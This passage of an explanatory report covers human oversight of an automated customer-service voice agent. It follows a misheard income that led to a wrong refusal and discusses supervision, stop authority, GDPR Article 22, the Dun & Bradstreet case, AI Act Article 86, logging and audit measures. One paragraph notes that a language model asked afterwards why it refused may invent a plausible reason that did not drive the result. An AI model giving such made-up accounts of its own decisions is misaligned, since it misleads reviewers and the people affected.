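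| What she has | The recording, the figures and the caller | Counts, warnings and parts of a few calls |
| What she can notice | That this caller's income is wrong | That refusals have doubled since noon |
| What she will probably miss | That other callers have the same problem | One plausible mistake |
| What she must be able to do | Correct the figure and decide again | Hold a result, take over a call, switch off a function |

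If the agent takes 1,000 calls an hour and each lasts four minutes, about 67 are in progress at any time. A supervisor who listens to whole calls hears 15 an hour, or 1.5 per cent. Reading live transcripts is faster but wouldn't reveal the misheard income. The EDPS report quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. A person can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and the refusal in the payment-plan call looks acceptable.

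An overseer can recognise some problems in time because they last longer than a sentence, such as repeated misunderstandings or a report of danger that the agent ignores. Software can move these calls to the top of her screen. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that help an overseer, although she then depends on the software to flag the right calls.

Her other task is to spot patterns. Suppose the agent can still refuse plans by itself, handles 50 requests an hour and normally refuses seven. After an update, it mistakes "nineteen" for "nine" more often, and refusals rise to 14 an hour. If the supplier sets an alarm at 14 refusals in an hour, chance alone will set it off about once every 14 ten-hour days. Once the fault begins, the alarm has a slightly better than even chance of going off each hour. The supervisor would typically learn of the fault within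 one or two hours, after seven to 14 callers have been wrongly refused.

Staff who take transferred calls may notice a recurring error sooner. If three employees each correct a misheard "nine hundred" in one morning, their reports can reveal the fault without any statistics, provided that reporting is easy and the reports reach the same person. A button marked "software misheard" would be enough.

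### When to stop the service

A supervisor who suspects a fault in the agent can take one call away from it, hold all its refusals, restore last week's version, or close the automated line. The best choice is usually the smallest step that reliably contains the harm.

With the faulty update, holding refusals sends 14 calls an hour to staff, which costs €84 an hour. Letting the agent continue produces about seven extra wrong refusals an hour, which cost €280 even at the lower figure of €40 each. The supervisor should hold the refusals as soon as the alarm goes off, before anyone knows the cause. Closing the whole line would send 1,000 calls an hour to staff who can complete about 135, and people with urgent problems would have to wait behind callers giving meter readings.

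Stopping the whole agent is right when the harm could occur in any call or when nobody can tell where it is occurring. If the agent reads out other customers' details, takes payments nobody requested or fails to pass on reports of danger, the long queue caused by stopping it is the lesser harm. Stopping it is also right if the log of its actions stops working, because staff could no longer find and reverse its mistakes. Calls in progress can go to the keypad menu that the supplier keeps for outages.

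The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. They will sometimes be wrong, and a supervisor who has to justify a 20-minute false alarm to a director will wait longer the next time. It makes sense to give someone on every shift, including nights, the authority to stop the agent alone, but to require two people and an identified cause before it starts again.

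### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Some critics think that a human overseer can do more harm than good. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that the human involvement required by EU law risks becoming an empty formality, and that the AI Act requires almost superhuman abilities of overseers. A supplier with an unreliable agent might find it cheaper to have someone confirm its refusals than to repair it, and could then tell a regulator that people make the decisions. If a refusal turned out to be wrong, the log would identify the person who had confirmed it.

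The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame when a system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the related example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many didn't have the time or didn't understand the system well enough.

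The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. In its checklist, it says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its makers have dealt with the risks. On that view, having staff correct 45 of every 140 refusals protects those callers, but the supplier should also make the agent read the income back or replace the recogniser. The number of refusals that staff overturn is better evidence of a defect than the number of handovers, since a supplier may want a person to approve correct refusals too.

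Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for a result only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. An employee who couldn't edit the income or hear the recording therefore isn't morally responsible for the wrong refusal, while the managers who designed her job may be. They caution that legal responsibility can differ, so this argument may not protect her in a disciplinary hearing. The EDPS wants organisations to look for the underlying cause after each failure. Here that would mean asking why the recording wasn't on her screen before asking why she confirmed the refusal.

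Fairness is another reason to keep a person involved. *Better Together* connects human oversight with fairness in several senses, including accountability, empathy and the absence of bias. A caller whose arrears began with an illness may well want to explain that to somebody, but a sympathetic employee is of limited help if she can't act on what she hears.

The criticism is convincing where a person confirms decisions without the means to change them. But removing that person wouldn't improve the decisions, and would leave nobody to hear "nineteen hundred". A supplier that can't give its staff the four conditions should treat its refusals as solely automated. It would then need one of the permitted grounds in Article 22, and couldn't avoid that requirement by having a member of staff confirm the refusals.

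### How the payment-plan call ends

In the version where the employee has authority, the call reaches her before the agent has refused anything. Her screen shows a pending request for eight instalments of €80. She asks what the caller takes home each month, hears "nineteen hundred" and enters it. The screen then shows that the software transcribed the amount as nine hundred, and she plays the clip.

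The clip confirms the figure and shows that the caller gave the same answer to the agent at the beginning. Without it, she might wonder whether the caller had worked out the rule and named a higher income to pass. She corrects the entry, the limit becomes €95, and the plan goes through. The caller gets a text message with the instalment dates, and she presses "software misheard". The conversation has taken about six minutes.

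In the other version, she has the same recording and eight minutes, but the income field is locked. She hears the mistake and tells the caller he is right, but she can only add a note to the account and give him the address of the complaints department. The refusal goes out that evening because no one with authority has read the note. The supplier's report lists the call as answered within three minutes and reviewed by a person.

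If the supplier's employee could at least suspend the refusal, the caller would not have to contest a decision that the employee already knows is wrong.

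## Review and challenge after the call

If the income field is locked in the payment-plan call, the refusal goes out even though an employee has heard the mistake and left a note on the account. Whether the caller gets the plan then depends on what the supplier does after the call.

Other callers cannot resolve a problem during the call. A lender's voice agent may record an applicant's income and leave the credit check to a program that runs overnight. Some callers hang up while they wait for a person. And some errors are noticed only through their effects. Suppose a customer reads out her meter as 48,215 and the software records 48,715. She has no reason to ask for a person. Two months later, her bill includes 500 kilowatt-hours that she never used, which cost €150 at 30 cents each.

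### From the notice to the repair

Callers can't easily check a refusal they have heard only once. The supplier should confirm it in a form the caller can keep, such as a letter or an email: "We refused your request to pay €640 in eight instalments. We recorded your monthly income as €900, and this plan requires at least €1,600. If our figure is wrong, tell us and a person will check it." A text message should leave out the figures, because other people may see the phone's screen. A caller who hung up before getting an answer should also get a message saying that the request is still open.

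Objecting should take no more effort than asking for the plan did. Where Article 22 gives the caller a right to contest the decision, it doesn't specify how he must do so, and the EDPS checklist includes accessible and user-friendly ways to appeal. This caller has already objected by telling an employee that the income was wrong, so her note should open the review without a letter from him. Anyone who objects by phone should reach staff directly, since an automated agent that misheard a number may mishear the objection too. Under the GDPR, people who dispute the accuracy of their data can also require a company to stop using it while it checks, with some exceptions. The supplier would then find it difficult to enforce a refusal that depends on the €900.

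The reviewer must then establish the facts afresh, not just apply the rule to €900 again. She should start from the recording and anything the caller has added. She shouldn't be the person who made or confirmed the refusal. For decisions with legal effects or a serious impact, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check independently, with a set procedure for disagreements. Two reviewers seem excessive for a decision about eight instalments of €80, but not for a decision to end someone's housing benefit.

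Under the GDPR, a company has to respond to such a request within one month, and can take two more if the case is complex or there are many requests. A month is too long if disconnection is two weeks away, and unnecessary for a review that takes eight minutes. The supplier could promise an answer within three working days and suspend the refusal until then. If it misses that deadline, the plan should start automatically. The same default would be unsafe for a request to replace a SIM card, because a fraudster could benefit from the delay.

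Suppose nobody opens the employee's note until three days after the call. The reviewer plays the clip and grants the plan, but by then the supplier has charged a €12 late fee and passed the debt to a collection firm. The supplier has to cancel the fee, take the debt back and correct the income figure. If it passed the wrong figure to the collection firm, the GDPR also requires it to tell the firm about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the caller borrowed money to pay the bill, he can claim the interest as compensation, but he would have to show that the supplier broke the GDPR and that this caused his loss. The supplier should also look for other callers whom the same software misheard, because most of them probably won't have objected.

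### What the company has to explain

The leading case on the reasons a company must give is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Contrary to this rating, the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so she went back to court.

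The Court of Justice held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and people have to be able to tell from it which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, and the company can't refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

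An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year. Those details would have helped a statistician check the agency's work, but most customers would find the kind of explanation the Court suggested more useful. A caller who hears "This plan requires at least €1,600" can tell at once that something is wrong, which they couldn't tell from "we assessed your income and payment details".

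The words "actually applied" matter for voice agents. If the supplier asks a language model after the call why it refused the plan, the model may produce a plausible reason that did not affect the result. The supplier should base its explanations on the rule and the figure recorded in the log.

The Court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check the data itself, which comes from the GDPR's general right of access. The right of access may be more useful to the caller with €1,900 a month. It lets him ask what income the supplier has recorded, and it applies even if the supplier argues that Article 22 is irrelevant because an employee made the decision.

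#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret prevented it from saying more. The Court of Justice ruled that a company can't decide this itself. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally excluded access where a trade secret was at risk. The Court rejected this because EU law requires a decision in each case, so a member state can't fix the result in advance.

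The supplier would struggle to claim that its 5 per cent rule is a secret, since its staff explain it to callers. It would have a stronger claim to secrecy for a model that predicts who will pay. The authority might let the supplier keep the model's exact weights confidential, but the caller would still need to learn which data affected the outcome and what would have changed it.

The judgment came more than five years after the first ruling in the woman's favour, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. Most callers will benefit more from a proper explanation in the supplier's first letter than from a right they have to enforce in court.

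### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it also covers a benefits officer who reads the system's recommendation and makes the decision herself. It is uncertain whether the GDPR's right to an explanation applies in that situation, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment dealt with solely automated decisions.

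Article 86 is otherwise narrow. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, excluding safety components in critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. It sets no deadline and doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect and remain secondary to the GDPR's. Article 86 may not apply to the payment plan, because it is uncertain whether the supplier's system is high-risk.

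It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended *Article 113* applies most of the Act from 2 August 2026 but postpones the classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments leave unchanged the dates of obligations they don't address. A benefits claimant could argue that the right already exists because Annex III lists the system. The city council could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules start, but it would lose little by giving the explanation anyway.

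### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer three days later can't ask the voice agent what happened and expect a reliable answer. She depends on what the supplier saved.

| Record | What it shows in the payment-plan case |
|---|---|
| Audio with timestamps | The caller said "nineteen hundred" |
| The transcript the agent used, if there was one | The software wrote "nine hundred" |
| Recognition confidence | The score was high, so the agent didn't ask again |
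| Data consulted | A debt of €640 and an income of €900 |
| Rule and model versions | The 5 per cent limit applied that day, and which recogniser was running |
| Action taken | The refusal, followed by a late fee |
| Requests for a person | Whether and when the caller asked, and how the system responded |

The version numbers can also help identify errors in other calls. If the supplier had installed a new recogniser the day before, it could search for every refusal since then and play back the income figures. If it has since raised the limit to 6 per cent, the reviewer also needs to know which rule applied when the caller rang. The EDPS checklist calls for evidence that staff can trace every decision to its grounds, and New York City's proposed rule on access to a person would require record-keeping.

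### How long to keep a recording

Callers have good reason to want some of this deleted. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) note that recordings are hard to anonymise because both the voice and the words can identify the speaker. Recordings may also pick up other people in the room. The guidelines concern assistants on phones and smart speakers, so they don't settle what a contact centre may keep, but the same GDPR principles apply to both. They describe voice data as inherently biometric, but the GDPR's special rules for biometric data apply only when a company uses the voice to identify someone uniquely, so storing a recording of the payment-plan call doesn't trigger them by itself.

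The EDPB wants companies to ask whether they still need the audio once they have a transcript. For many purposes the transcript is enough, but companies need the audio in a dispute about a misheard number, because the caller is disputing the transcript itself.

Each purpose needs its own retention period, and keeping recordings indefinitely is unlawful even if users can delete them. A supplier could delete the audio of general enquiries within days, keep meter readings until customers have had time to check the next bill, and keep refusals until the period for objecting and any review are over. In the earlier example, the agent refused seven payment plans in 1,000 calls, so the longest period would apply to fewer than 1 per cent of recordings. The supplier should also apply that period to calls in which someone asked for a person and didn't reach one, because otherwise it would delete the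 evidence about callers who never got a result.

A company that keeps a recording as evidence can't automatically use it for something else. In the EDPB's view, improving a service is usually not necessary for the customer's contract, so the supplier needs another legal basis before it trains its recogniser on disputed calls. This makes it harder to use the calls that would improve the recogniser the most.

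The caller can ask for a copy of both the audio and the transcript in a common format. The EDPB adds that people shouldn't use the right of access to get around limits on retention, so a supplier needn't keep every call in case somebody asks for it. But a supplier that has deleted the audio can't prove what the caller said if he disputes the income in the transcript. It should then accept a payslip or bank statement instead of treating the transcript as correct.

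### Measures an auditor can check

Reviewing one case doesn't show whether the service works for other callers. An operator or regulator can check this with four measures, provided everyone uses the same definitions.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Successful requests | Callers who reached a person, divided by callers who asked for one |
| Time to a person | Time from the first request until someone who can decide the case answers |
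| Reversal rate | Reviewed decisions that changed, divided by all reviewed decisions |
| Group differences | The first three measures, compared between groups of callers |

The logged success rate for requests to speak to a person covers only the requests that the software recognises. Suppose 2,000 callers ask for a person, the software recognises 1,800 of the requests, and 1,710 callers reach one. The logged success rate is 95 per cent, but the true rate is 85.5 per cent. To estimate how many requests the software missed, an auditor has to listen to a random sample of all calls, including those without a logged request.

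The *time to a person* should include the minutes a caller spends repeating a request that the software missed. Averages can make waits look shorter than they were, as when the US Social Security Administration counted callbacks as zero-minute waits. A better measure is the time within which 95 per cent of callers got through, with callers who hung up listed separately.

#### What a low reversal rate means

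A low *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers overturn, can mean either that the decisions were good or that the reviewers missed most of the errors. The same ambiguity affects the agreement rate described earlier. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the reversal rate is the share of decisions that were wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewers caught. For example, reviewers at two suppliers might each examine 140 refusals and reverse four, a rate of 2.9 per cent. If five refusals were wrong at the first supplier and 45 at the second, the first supplier's reviewers missed one error and the second's missed 41.

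To tell them apart, somebody has to re-examine the refusals that reviewers upheld. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10 per cent, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Ten per cent of the 136 upheld refusals is about 14. An auditor who plays the recordings for a random sample of 14 would have a less than 1 per cent chance of finding no mistakes at the second supplier, but would probably find none at the first.

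A high reversal rate can also mislead. Suppose the second supplier reviews refusals only when callers object, and 30 of the 140 do. If 20 of those callers are right, the reversal rate is 67 per cent, but another 25 wrong refusals go uncorrected because nobody complained.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, would shift the burden away from those 25 callers. They call Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right" and argue that a company's duty to show that it complies with the law should include human intervention. The supplier would plan the intervention in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, and keep checking that it works. "Unenforceable" is a little strong, since they also report that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million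 in 2021, partly for lacking the safeguards that Article 22 requires. But their main point applies well to the voice line, because a caller who trusts a wrong refusal won't ask for a review.

#### Comparing groups

*Group differences* are hard to measure because a supplier usually doesn't know a caller's accent or disability. It shouldn't guess from the voice either, as the EDPB advises against analysing voices to work out people's illnesses or circumstances. Volunteers can make test calls, but a small test provides little evidence. If 95 of 100 callers in one group reach a person and 90 of 100 in another, the difference could easily be chance.

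Even with large samples, two measures of fairness can disagree. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 callers in one group qualify for a plan, and 300 of 1,000 in another. With the error rates from the earlier handover example, the agent wrongly refuses 5 per cent of qualified callers in both groups, which seems fair. But a perfect review would reverse 32 per cent of refusals in the first group and only 2 per cent in the second, which looks like discrimination. Langer and colleagues note that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. For wrong refusals, the share of qualified callers whom the agent turns away seems the better test, but measuring it requires finding out which callers qualified.

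Before an audit, the supplier should decide which results would count as failure and what it would change in response, so that it can't explain away a bad result.

The payment-plan case would score well on most of these four measures, because the caller reached a person within three minutes and the review corrected the mistake. None of the measures shows that he waited another three days after an employee found the mistake. The supplier could also record that delay by counting the days from a wrong decision until its last consequence is repaired, which for this caller is when the collection firm closes its file.
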